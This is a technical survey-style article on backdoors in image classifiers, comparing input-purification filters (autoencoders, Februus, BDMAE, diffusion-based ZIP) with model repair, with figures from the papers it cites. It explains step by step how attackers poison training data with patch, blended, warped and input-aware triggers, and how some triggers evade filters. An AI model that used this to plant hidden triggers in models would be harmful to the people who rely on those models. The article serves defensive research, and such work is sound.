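# Backdoor defence by repairing the model or by purifying each input

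## Backdoors, and the two places where they can be removed

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training and that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker, a faint overlay, a slight distortion or a phrase. The network works normally on all other inputs. A defender who suspects a backdoor can filter each input to remove anything that might be a trigger before the network classifies it, or change the network's weights once so that the trigger stops working. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that most of this research concerns image classifiers.

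### How an attacker plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that later papers still use as their first test. In its scenario, a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The customer checks the finished network on a private set of test images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer therefore has to deliver a network that is accurate on ordinary images and wrong only on chosen ones.

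Gu and colleagues tried this on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set. The resulting network classified 90.3% of the stop signs that had the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

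In notation, let D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)} be the clean training set, where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its true label. Let T(x) be the image x with the trigger applied, and let t be the target label, the class the attacker wants. The attacker picks a subset I of the images and trains the network on

D_p = D ∪ {(T(xᵢ), t) : i ∈ I}.

The ratio ρ = |I| / N is the poisoning rate. The attacker wants the trained classifier f to meet two conditions:

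- f(x) = y for a clean image x with true label y;
- f(T(x)) = t for the same image with the trigger.

In the traffic-sign experiment, only stop signs received the trigger. Later tests mostly use an "all-to-one" version, in which images from every class receive the trigger and the same target label.

The attacker does not need to change the training procedure. The relabelled images in D_p share one feature that predicts their label, so a network trained to reduce error on D_p comes to rely on that feature. The attack needs few such images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, and the trained network then assigned the target label to over 90% of test images containing the trigger.

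*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists five ways to introduce a backdoor besides outsourced training: a compromised software library, a pretrained model from a public repository, data from untrusted sources, a malicious participant in collaborative training, and tampering with the weights after deployment. Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, because the test images do not contain the trigger. Conventional data poisoning is easier to notice because it lowers overall accuracy. A backdoor also differs from an adversarial example, which is a perturbation that an attacker computes, usually for one particular input, to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

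### Three measures

Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that receive their true label. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered images that receive their true label.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean images and 1,000 triggered images, and none of the triggered images belong to the target class. The table gives invented counts for an undefended network and two defences.

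| | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images: target label | 970 | 30 | 60 |
| Triggered images: true label | 20 | 520 | 880 |
| Triggered images: some other label | 10 | 450 | 60 |
| Clean images: true label | 940 | 900 | 930 |
| **Attack success rate** | 97% | 3% | 6% |
| **Recovered accuracy** | 2% | 52% | 88% |
| **Clean accuracy** | 94% | 90% | 93% |

A is the better defence if judged only by attack success rate, but it misclassifies nearly half of the triggered images. It stops the attacker from choosing the label without always restoring the correct one, so a stop sign with a yellow square may now be classified as a warning sign. Even a classifier that always returned the same label, other than t, would have an attack success rate of zero.

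Real defences show the same gap between blocking the attack and recovering the true label. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested simple image transformations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, against a trigger that varies from image to image. Strong blurring cut the attack success rate from 98.4% to 8.4% but recovered the true label for only 53.1% of the triggered images. Shrinking each image and padding its border gave a similar attack success rate, 7.1%, and recovered the true label for 80.6%.

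Since no image can receive both labels, attack success rate and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%, and the shortfall is the share of triggered images given some third label. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 11,492 pairings of attack and defence, found that this shortfall grew with the number of classes. It was smallest on CIFAR-10 and rose with 43 classes of traffic sign, then 100 classes, then 200. The paper concludes that recovery is harder when there are more labels. Low accuracy on clean images probably explains part of the pattern. One of the networks tested, trained normally, classifies only 57.81% of clean images correctly on the 200-class set, so even a perfect defence would leave a large shortfall there. Recovered accuracy therefore makes sense only alongside the same network's clean accuracy. Low clean accuracy cannot explain the result for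 traffic signs, where the same network is more accurate than on CIFAR-10 but the shortfall is still larger.

Definitions also vary. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts attack success only on images from outside the target class. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits that restriction from its formula. Under that formula, with ten equally common classes, a network with no backdoor would score around 10% by classifying the target class correctly. Recovered accuracy also has several names. Wu and colleagues call it R-Acc, and Sun and colleagues call it BA, which readers can easily misread as "benign accuracy", another name for clean accuracy.

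Many papers omit the measures that would expose a defence like A. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, attack success rate was reported for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences. Clean accuracy was reported for about 48% and 39%, and recovered accuracy is not among the survey's common metrics.

### The main kinds of trigger

The yellow square is a patch, which replaces the pixels in one small region. With a mask m that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern p, the triggered image is

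T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch is a local trigger: most of the image stays as it was, and a defender who finds the region can cover it.

A blended trigger spreads over the whole image. Chen and colleagues mixed each picture with a fixed pattern k, in one case a Hello Kitty cartoon:

T(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x.

The number α sets how visible the pattern is. An attacker can use a small α in the training images, where a person might notice the pattern, and a larger one during the attack, when a stronger pattern works better. The pattern also isn't confined to a small region that a defence could cover up. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, most defences easily handled the BadNets patch, but the blended attack remained difficult on all four datasets.

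Both of these triggers add something foreign to the picture, whereas Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, moved the existing pixels. They drew random displacements at the points of a coarse grid, 4 by 4 in their experiments, interpolated between them to get a smooth warp, and used the same warp for all images. At first their networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the process, which made the backdoor easy to detect, so they also trained on images with randomly altered warps and correct labels so that only the exact warp would work. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on 99.55% of warped images, with 94.15% clean accuracy. People who inspected the pictures misjudged 38.6% of the warped ones, against 8.7% of those with a patch. The attacker must control the training process as well as the data.

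An input-aware trigger is different for every image. In an earlier paper, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran trained a second network to produce a trigger pattern for each image. During training they also pasted patterns made for one image onto another and kept the true label, which taught the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. On CIFAR-10, matched triggers succeeded 99.32% of the time, and the classifier still correctly labelled 88.16% of images carrying a trigger made for a different image. The attack defeats any defence that reconstructs one universal trigger and checks it on a set of clean images.

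In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, because anyone who checks the data could spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The trigger can have any shape. Adding a trigger alone is not enough, because the network can classify these images by their ordinary content without learning the trigger. When Turner and colleagues tried it, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class, even with a quarter of the images poisoned. The attack worked after they slightly distorted the poisoned images, which made the ordinary content harder to classify and the trigger easier to learn. Clean-label attacks can still require many poisoned images. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two such attacks reached success rates of only 48.18% and 1.78% with a tenth of the target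 class poisoned, so the tests against them used half of it.

### Cleaning the input or repairing the network

Input purification puts a filter P in front of the network f, so the system returns f(P(x)) instead of f(x). The backdoor stays in the unchanged network, and any image that bypasses the filter or passes through with its trigger intact still activates it. The filter also runs on every image, nearly all of them harmless, and the detail it destroys lowers accuracy on clean images.

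Model repair replaces f with a new network f′. The defender does this once, and afterwards the network runs as before. Repair doesn't remove the trigger from the image, so f′ has to classify a stop sign with the yellow square still on it. Defenders usually repair a model by pruning, which deletes neurons, or by fine-tuning, which trains the network a little further. Most versions need clean reference data, meaning trusted images without triggers. Several fine-tuning defences in BackdoorBench used 5% of the training set for this.

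Whether repair can work depends on how the network stores the backdoor, including whether it has overfitted to the trigger, which is disputed. In one traffic-sign network from the original experiments, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. Those neurons are an obvious target for pruning. But retraining on clean data left part of the damage in place. When they retrained the final layers of a backdoored US-sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was added.

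The choice between the two approaches depends first on what the defender has access to. A defender who holds the weights (white-box access) can prune or fine-tune the model, read its internal activations, and compute which parts of an image most affect the prediction. This defender can also use the network's internals to purify inputs. Februus, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), computes a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to the predicted class, cuts out the most influential one, and fills the hole with a generative network trained on clean, unlabelled images. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository typically gets the weights but not the training data.

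A defender who can only query a service (black-box access) sends an image and receives an answer, which in the strictest case is a label with no confidence score. This defender cannot repair the model and can only alter the image, query again and compare labels. Sun and colleagues work under these conditions, and also assume that the defender does not know whether the network has a backdoor or whether a given image has a trigger. Purification must therefore leave clean images nearly as easy to classify as before.

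### Why rejecting suspicious inputs is not enough

Many run-time defences only detect triggered inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lays other image patterns over the incoming image and measures how much the predicted class varies. The class changes with the overlay for an ordinary image but tends to stay at the target label for a triggered one, so STRIP flags images with low entropy (little randomness across the predictions).

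An alarm is useful where a system can safely refuse an input. A face-recognition system can keep a door shut and alert a guard. Doan and colleagues use the ​case of a car approaching a junction, where refusal is not a safe default, to argue that discarding an input is often not an option. The car must decide in time, even with the sticker on the stop sign. If a detector discards the image, the car has no reading of the sign, which may serve the attacker about as well as a wrong reading. Purification and repair both aim to return the true label, and recovered accuracy measures whether they do.

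### The generative models behind input filters

Most of the stronger purifiers rely on a network that can redraw an image. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Detail that does not fit the patterns in its training images tends to be lost, and the defender hopes this includes the trigger. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in missing pieces. The one that Sun and colleagues use divides an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and can restore the recognisable content when 75% of them are hidden, so a defender can hide a suspicious patch and have the model fill in what probably belongs there. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image over many small steps. To purify an input, the defender adds enough noise to obscure the trigger and has the model remove the noise, which redraws the whole picture, including the clean regions. All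 three can come pretrained on public images and need no access to the suspect network's weights, so a defender who can only query that network can still use them. Their shared weakness is that they restore what was common in their own training data, so they may change details the classifier needs when an image is unlike that data.

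## Pretrained autoencoders as input filters: from Neural Trojans to BDMAE

In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) put an autoencoder in front of a backdoored network and also tried retraining the network, so their experiment compares input purification with model repair on the same backdoors. Later filters redraw only a suspicious part of the image. They differ in how they find that part and in how much the defender must know about the classifier and its input images.

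### An autoencoder compared with retraining

Liu and colleagues consider a company that buys a finished network from a vendor. The network reads MNIST digits, which are small greyscale images of handwritten numerals, and has a single hidden layer of 300 neurons. A dishonest vendor adds 864 images of the numeral 4 in various computer fonts, all given the target label, to the 60,000 handwritten training images. The trigger is the whole image rather than a patch on top of an ordinary digit, and only the printed style separates these fours from handwritten ones.

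They trained ten backdoored networks, one for each possible target label, and one clean network. On average, the backdoored networks gave the target label to 99.2% of the printed fours. These networks' accuracy on handwriting was 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for the clean network.

The filter is an autoencoder g with three hidden layers. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction:

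E = (1/2n) · Σᵢ ‖g(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖².

Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the 60,000 handwritten images without their labels, so that it learned only the patterns of handwriting. They then gave the classifier the autoencoder's output g(x) in place of the original image x. The autoencoder reproduced handwritten digits almost unchanged but distorted printed fours, sometimes so badly that a person could not tell which numeral they showed.

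The repair consisted of further training each backdoored network on correctly labelled handwritten digits. It took more than 10,000 images to bring the attack success rate below 10%.

| | Autoencoder filter | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Attack success rate after | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Loss of clean accuracy | 2.36 points | about 2 points |
| Clean reference data | 60,000 images, no labels | 12,000 images with labels |
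| Access to the network | inputs and outputs | weights that the defender can change |
| Running cost | one autoencoder pass per image | none after retraining |

Retraining looks slightly better on attack success rate, but the filter's 9.8% is about what a network with no backdoor would score in this test. Such a network gives each printed four exactly one of the ten labels, so its success rate averaged over ten target labels is 10%. A more direct comparison also shows that the filter removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect, since the backdoored networks behind it gave the same answer as the clean network on 96.8% of the printed fours.

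Liu and colleagues did not measure recovered accuracy, so neither result shows that the networks classified the printed fours correctly. The retraining figure rules out full recovery. One of the ten networks had "4" as its target label, which is also the true label. If that network had classified every printed four correctly, it would have scored 100% and brought the average to at least 10%. The average was 5.9%, so that network misclassified at least 41% of the printed fours.

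Neural Trojans also tested a detector built from ten decision trees, one per digit, which flagged an image if no tree accepted it. It caught 99.8% of the printed fours but also rejected 12.2% of the handwritten digits. Like retraining, it needed labelled images.

The filter's advantage was that it worked on a network whose weights the defender could neither read nor change. But the test was easy in one respect, because a printed numeral differs from handwriting everywhere, while a stop sign with a sticker looks ordinary over most of its surface. To remove the sticker, this kind of filter would have to compress and redraw the entire photograph, and it would probably lose detail that the classifier uses.

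### Februus: cutting out one region and filling it

Februus, the filter by Doan and colleagues, damages only the region of the image that most influences the prediction. It relies on the backdoor's strength, because a small sticker that overrides the rest of the picture must contribute heavily to the predicted class.

The heatmap comes from GradCAM, a standard tool for explaining image classifiers. Let y_c be the network's score for the class it predicts, and let aᵢ be the i-th feature map in the last convolutional layer, a coarse grid that records where one learned feature appears. GradCAM weights each feature map by the average effect of its values on the score, then adds the weighted maps together:

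αᵢ = (1/Z) · Σₖ Σₗ ∂y_c / ∂aᵢ(k, l),

H = ReLU(Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ).

Here k and l run over the Z positions in the grid, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Februus scales H to run from 0 to 1, then places a box of neutral colour over every part of the image where H exceeds a threshold.

The box removes the trigger but also hides part of the scene, and classifying the image in that state lowered accuracy by up to 10%. A generative adversarial network therefore fills the hole. One network, the generator, paints the missing region, while two others, the discriminators, learn to tell painted images from real ones. One discriminator processes the whole picture to check that the filling suits the scene, and the other processes only the filled region to check its detail. Because the defender cannot know the trigger's shape or position, Doan and colleagues trained the generator on grey boxes of random size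 in random places.

The generator learns from unlabelled images, but they must come from the classifier's own domain, such as faces for a face-recognition system. Setting the threshold requires labels. Doan and colleagues set it once for each task, at values from 0.5 to 0.8, to remove as much as they could while accuracy on labelled test images fell by less than two points.

They tested stickers, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo as triggers, all with a 100% attack success rate before the defence.

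| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovered accuracy | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% | 0.25% |
| German traffic signs | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% | 0.00% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% | 0.12% |
| Faces, 170 people | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% | 0.00% |

On both sets of traffic signs, Februus did more harm to clean images than to triggered ones, probably because it always removes the most influential region. That region is the sticker on a triggered sign, but on a clean sign it is part of the sign itself, perhaps the digits of a speed limit, and the generator may not restore it correctly.

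A harder case was a backdoor that worked only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people. Februus cut the backdoor's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%. Doan and colleagues could have lowered it further by removing more of each image, but this would have reduced accuracy.

When Sun and colleagues tested Februus on other networks, its results depended heavily on the heatmap. They replaced GradCAM with two later versions better suited to deep networks and picked the best of three thresholds for each attack, which favours Februus. On CIFAR-10, the better heatmap gave a recovered accuracy of 91.2% with the small network that Doan and colleagues had used and 77.5% with VGG16, a deeper network. On faces, with a 50-layer network, Februus recovered the true label for about 89% of triggered images but classified no more than 65.5% of clean images correctly, down from 95.5%.

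The threshold mattered as much. For a 2-by-2-pixel white patch on German traffic signs, increasing the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 raised clean accuracy from 45.0% to 83.6% but cut recovered accuracy from 91.5% to 22.4%. No threshold in between gave good results on both. Sun and colleagues could not test Februus on ImageNet because no suitable generator was available.

### BDMAE: finding the trigger from labels and restorations

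Sun and colleagues designed a filter, Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder (BDMAE), that needs no gradients, labelled images or domain-specific generator. It uses an autoencoder to repaint parts of an image, then locates the trigger by comparing the repainted copies with the original and checking which labels the classifier gives them. The autoencoder is publicly available and pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The settings stay the same for every dataset and attack, since a defender who sees one image at a time has nothing to tune them on.

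The defender records the label ŷ = f(x) that the classifier gives the incoming image, then resizes the image to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the autoencoder accepts. Each of the 14 × 14 = 196 patches covers 16 by 16 pixels. A random mask hides 147 patches, or 75%, and the autoencoder fills them in from the 49 visible patches. The defender then returns the image to its original size and restores the original pixels in the visible patches. The defender does this with five masks, repeats the whole procedure five times, and runs the classifier on each of the 25 restored images.

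The i-th mask in repeat o is m(o,i), where 1 marks a hidden patch and 0 marks a visible one. The restored picture is x̃(o,i), and its label is ŷ(o,i). BDMAE uses these to compute two scores for every patch.

**The image-similarity score.** Within each repeat, the defender merges the five restored pictures into a single picture x̃(o) that contains no original pixels:

x̃(o) = [Σᵢ x̃(o,i) ⊙ m(o,i)] ⊘ [Σᵢ m(o,i)].

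BDMAE first enlarges the masks to the size of the image, and ⊘ denotes pixel-by-pixel division. Each patch in x̃(o) is the average of the autoencoder's reconstructions of that patch when it was hidden. The sampling ensures that each patch is hidden by at least one of the five masks.

A trigger has little to do with the rest of the scene, so the autoencoder is unlikely to paint it back. The merged picture should match the original everywhere except around the trigger. BDMAE measures the match with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares a small window u of one picture with the window v at the same place in the other:

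SSIM(u, v) = [(2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂)] / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)].

The μ terms are the average brightness of the windows, σᵤ² and σᵥ² their variances, σᵤᵥ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ constants. Identical windows score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The score for each patch is the average mismatch over the N_o = 5 repeats, on the 14 by 14 grid:

S_image = (1/N_o) · Σₒ [1 − resize(SSIM(x, x̃(o)); 14, 14)].

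**The label-change score.** If hiding a patch tends to change the classifier's answer, the patch may contain the trigger. With N_i = 5 masks per repeat,

S_label = (1/(N_o·N_i)) · Σₒ,ᵢ m(o,i) · 1[ŷ(o,i) ≠ ŷ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A patch's score is simply the share of the 25 masks that both hid it and changed the label.

This signal can be weak, as an idealised case shows. Suppose a trigger fits inside one patch, and the label changes exactly when a mask hides that patch. A mask hides the trigger patch 75% of the time, so its expected score is 0.75. A clean patch scores only when the same mask hides both it and the trigger, so its expected score is about 0.56. If the trigger instead covers four patches and still works when any one of them is visible, a mask hides all four only 31% of the time. Trigger patches then score about 0.31 and clean patches about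 0.23. With 25 masks, chance alone moves a patch's score by roughly 0.1, which is more than the difference between trigger and clean patches.

The two scores suit different triggers. On CIFAR-10 with a coloured single-pixel trigger, the base autoencoder gave a recovered accuracy of 73.4% with the image score alone and 91.0% with the label score alone. The image score did worse because one odd pixel barely affects structural similarity. Sun and colleagues found that the label score became less reliable as triggers grew, since random masks seldom covered the whole trigger.

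Triggers are usually connected shapes, so BDMAE next refines its scores by testing connected groups of suspicious patches. It selects the L highest-scoring patches as candidates. For the image score, L is the number of patches that score at least 0.2. For the label score, L is the sum of all the scores, about 110 in the single-patch example above.

Each round starts a group T from the highest-scoring candidate and adds patches one at a time until it holds half of the candidates. The next patch is the one with the largest value of

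(S[t] + 0.5 · 1[t is next to a patch in T]) · σₜ,

where σₜ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The bonus of 0.5 favours neighbours, and the random factor makes each round try a different group. The autoencoder fills in the group and the classifier labels the result. If the label differs from ŷ, every patch in the group gains 0.05 and the other half of the candidates lose 0.05. If the label stays the same, the group loses 0.05 and the others gain it.

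A patch's score can change by as much as 0.5 over ten rounds, so patches that repeatedly affect the result stand out. When Sun and colleagues removed the bonus for neighbours, accuracy dropped on input-aware triggers, which in these tests were irregular coloured curves and shapes.

The final score S is the average of S_image and S_label. BDMAE uses five thresholds (0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4) because a single one may not suit every kind of trigger and image. For each threshold, the autoencoder repaints the patches that score at least that much. BDMAE then merges the five results with the same averaging rule as before. A patch that scores above 0.6 is an average of five versions, a patch that scores 0.42 comes from one version, and a patch that scores below 0.4 keeps its original pixels. If more than a quarter of the patches reach the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five thresholds until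 no more than a quarter do. The classifier's label for the merged image is the final answer.

### The cost of one image

The settings fix the number of passes. Refinement runs separately on each of the two scores, so its ten rounds count twice.

| Stage | Autoencoder passes | Classifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the incoming image | 0 | 1 |
| Random masks, 5 repeats of 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Refinement, 10 rounds for each score | 20 | 20 |
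| Restoration at 5 thresholds | 5 | 0 |
| Label of the purified image | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **50** | **47** |

An undefended system makes one classifier call per input. The 2017 filter adds one autoencoder pass, while Februus adds a backward pass through the classifier for the heatmap, one generator pass and a second classification.

Batching can keep the delay below 50 times that of one pass, since all 25 random masks can run as a single batch, and so can the five thresholds. Refinement is slower because each round depends on the scores from the previous one. That leaves about twelve sequential steps, ten of them refinement rounds. Batching does not reduce the total computation, however, and a customer charged per query by a cloud service would pay for 47 queries to classify one picture, whether or not it contains a trigger.

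Some of this computation may be unnecessary. Sun and colleagues found that two repeats were enough for the image score, while the label score generally needed all five. Using only the label score would take 40 autoencoder passes and 37 classifier calls.

### Results by dataset

Sun and colleagues tested a base autoencoder with 12 encoder layers and a large one with 24 wider layers. The following averages cover triggers that were patches of one to three pixels a side, and icons of 15 by 15 pixels on the larger images. The ImageNet subsets contain 10, 50 and 100 classes.

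| Images | Clean accuracy before | Clean, base | Clean, large | Recovered, base | Recovered, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Faces, 170 people | 95.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% | 79.9% | 83.9% | 81.1% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% | 61.7% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 76.1% |
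| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% | 59.0% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 73.9% |

BDMAE blocked these attacks on all six datasets. Before the defence, the attack success rate was between 89% and 100%. BDMAE with the large autoencoder reduced it to 2.2% on faces, 3.9% on the ten-class ImageNet subset, and well below 1% for most triggers on the 100-class subset. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, the rate was 0.7% with BDMAE and more than 15% with DiffPure, a filter that redraws the whole picture with a diffusion model.

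The filter reduced accuracy on clean images, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the large autoencoder and by 12.8 points on the 100-class ImageNet subset. A defender who used it on that subset would misclassify about 30% of harmless images, up from about 18% without it.

Simple transformations sometimes did as well as BDMAE. Strong blurring of the traffic signs gave 97.7% clean accuracy and 94.9% recovered accuracy, close to BDMAE's results with a tiny fraction of the computation. Against a one-pixel trigger on the 100-class ImageNet subset, shrinking and padding the image recovered 74.6% of true labels, compared with 73.8% for BDMAE, and kept clean accuracy at 76.7%. But these transformations failed on larger triggers. Against one of the icons, shrinking recovered 25.6% of true labels and BDMAE recovered 71.4%. Strong blurring recovered the true labels of only 10.4% of triggered faces. BDMAE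 handled both small and large triggers with one setting, which is useful because a defender does not know the trigger size in advance.

BDMAE worked less well against harder triggers. On CIFAR-10, input-aware triggers still succeeded 10.5% of the time with the base autoencoder and 13.0% with the large one. On traffic signs, the rates were 21.4% and 27.4%. When the trigger was a faint square of random noise in the lower right corner of photographs from the ten-class subset, BDMAE with the large autoencoder recovered the true label for 73.1% of them, while slightly shrinking the images recovered it for 83.3%. Sun and colleagues call this attack "Blended", but the noise covers only a corner, whereas Chen and colleagues mixed a cartoon into the whole picture.

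### How much depends on the pretrained autoencoder

The autoencoder did the most damage on photographs from ImageNet, the dataset it learned from, and almost none on tiny pictures of traffic signs. This is surprising because one might expect a pretrained filter to do worst on images unlike those it learned from.

Sun and colleagues also ran the filter on networks that had never been backdoored. Clean accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet subset still fell from 82.7% to 69.8% with the large autoencoder, so the backdoor is not responsible for the loss. They describe accuracy on clean networks as minimally affected, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where it fell from 93.8% to 93.3%, but not for ImageNet.

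Image detail explains part of it. CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images have only 32 by 32 pixels, so after enlargement they are smooth and easy to fill in. Photographs of 224 by 224 pixels contain texture and background that no model could predict exactly from the surrounding patches. Sun and colleagues note that structural similarity can be very low there even without a trigger, which raises the image score of clean patches. The scores for one icon trigger on the 100-class subset show the effect:

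| Large autoencoder, one icon trigger | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image score only | 68.9% | 46.4% |
| Label score only | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| Both scores | 69.4% | 71.4% |

Dropping the image score improved both figures, although combining the two scores helps with large triggers on small images. A defender with no labelled images could not discover that the combination made results worse here. Raising the thresholds when too many patches look suspicious limits the harm. Without that step, clean accuracy with both scores was 62.9%.

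Even with the label score alone, clean accuracy was about nine points below the undefended network's 82.4%. The refinement test probably causes the rest of the loss. BDMAE treats a patch as suspicious if repainting it changes the label. On a clean photograph of a bird, repainting part of the bird can also change the label, if the result looks like another species. BDMAE then repaints the patches that the classifier needs. When a strong trigger is present, repainting the bird leaves the target label in place, so BDMAE flags the trigger instead. This would also explain why, on the two larger ImageNet subsets, the filtered system classified triggered images more accurately than clean ones.

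On this account, the loss should grow when the classes are harder to tell apart. With the same image size and autoencoder, it rose from 5.6 points with 10 ImageNet classes to 11.4 with 50 and 12.8 with 100. The number of classes cannot be the only factor, since the loss was only 2.6 points for faces of 170 people at the same image size. The classifier also affects the loss, which rose to 6 points on the faces when Sun and colleagues replaced the 50-layer face-recognition network with VGG16.

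A better autoencoder helps most where the base version loses the most clean accuracy. On the 100-class subset, the large version cut this loss from 23.3 points to 12.8 and raised recovered accuracy by 6 points. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, where the base version already restored the pictures well enough, clean accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The autoencoder in BDMAE is replaceable, so a defender could substitute a stronger public model without changing the classifier. The results on input-aware triggers suggest that this would not help in every case, and 50 passes through a larger model also require more computation.

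### Why it suits black-box services, and only local triggers

BDMAE works even when a service returns only a label. Its label score and refinement rounds depend only on whether two labels match, and its image score compares images without using the classifier, so the defender needs no confidence values, weights or training data. Februus cannot run on such a service because it needs the classifier's gradients to compute its heatmap. The 2017 autoencoder also works with labels alone, but the defender must first collect thousands of images like those the service handles.

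Because it works from labels, BDMAE is also less sensitive to the classifier's design. On CIFAR-10, its recovered accuracy with the large autoencoder was 91.1% for an 18-layer network and 90.2% for the small network from the Februus experiments. When there is no backdoor and repainting never changes the label, S_label is zero everywhere. Before refinement, a patch then reaches the lowest threshold of 0.4 only if its image score is at least 0.8, so most of a smooth, predictable picture is left unchanged.

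The same property makes the method fail when a trigger covers the whole image. A random mask leaves a quarter of the patches visible, and each of them still contains part of the pattern. If that is enough to activate the backdoor, the label never changes and S_label stays at zero, just as it would for a harmless image. The image score does not help much, because no patch stands out when the pattern is everywhere, and the autoencoder may even continue the pattern from the visible patches into the hidden ones. BDMAE also repaints at most a quarter of the patches, so at least three quarters of an image-wide trigger would reach the classifier even if the scores were perfect. WaNet-style triggers warp the image itself, so there is no foreign object to cut out.

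Sun and colleagues restrict their claims to local triggers for this reason. For triggers that cover the whole image, they suggest transforming the image before BDMAE processes it, and point to ZIP, a diffusion-based filter that starts with such a transformation.

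## Diffusion models as input filters: ZIP, SampDetox and TRIM

When a trigger covers the whole image, a filter cannot remove it by cutting out one region. *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested BDMAE against such triggers on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded on 96.5% of images blended with a cartoon and 50.6% of warped images. A filter has to redraw the whole image to remove such a trigger, and a diffusion model can do this while usually keeping the scene recognisable.

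DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds noise to the whole image and then removes it. Sun and colleagues compared it with BDMAE on local triggers, but used only 500 test images because sampling was so slow. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure cut the attack success rate from 99.0% to 16.2% or 15.6%, depending on the sampling method, while BDMAE cut it to less than 1%. The difference between the two sampling methods is about three images and could easily be chance.

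Nie and colleagues designed DiffPure to remove adversarial perturbations, which are too faint to see. Sun and colleagues suggest that backdoor triggers are harder to remove completely. Adding more noise would destroy more triggers, but the diffusion model would then have to generate more of the picture. DiffPure already lowered accuracy on clean images, probably because it altered details such as those that identify a face.

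### ZIP: blur the image, then restore it

ZIP (zero-shot image purification), which Yucheng Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, damages the trigger before diffusion starts. In the version that *BDFirewall* (2025) describes, ZIP converts the image to grey and blurs it by averaging neighbouring pixels. A pretrained diffusion model then restores colour and detail, guided by the damaged image so that the result shows the same scene.

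Suppose, for simplicity, that the blur replaces each 4 by 4 block of pixels with its average. The diffusion model then fills in natural-looking detail, and the restored image should have roughly the same block averages. A single white pixel on a black background raises its block's average by only a sixteenth of the full range, so the restored block may be only slightly brighter. But if a white patch fills the block, the average is pure white, and the restoration reproduces the patch.

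This would explain why ZIP does worse on larger patches. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) found that with ZIP in place, the attack succeeded on 5.6% of CIFAR-10 images with a 3-by-3-pixel patch and 39.1% of those with a 7-by-7 patch. *BadToken* (2025) describes a similar failure on an image-captioning model, where patches in particular could reappear after purification. BDFirewall attributes ZIP's weakness to its use of the same global treatment for every trigger.

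ZIP purifies each image without querying the classifier, so a customer of a black-box service pays for one query per image, compared with 47 for BDMAE.

### SampDetox: weak noise everywhere, strong noise in places

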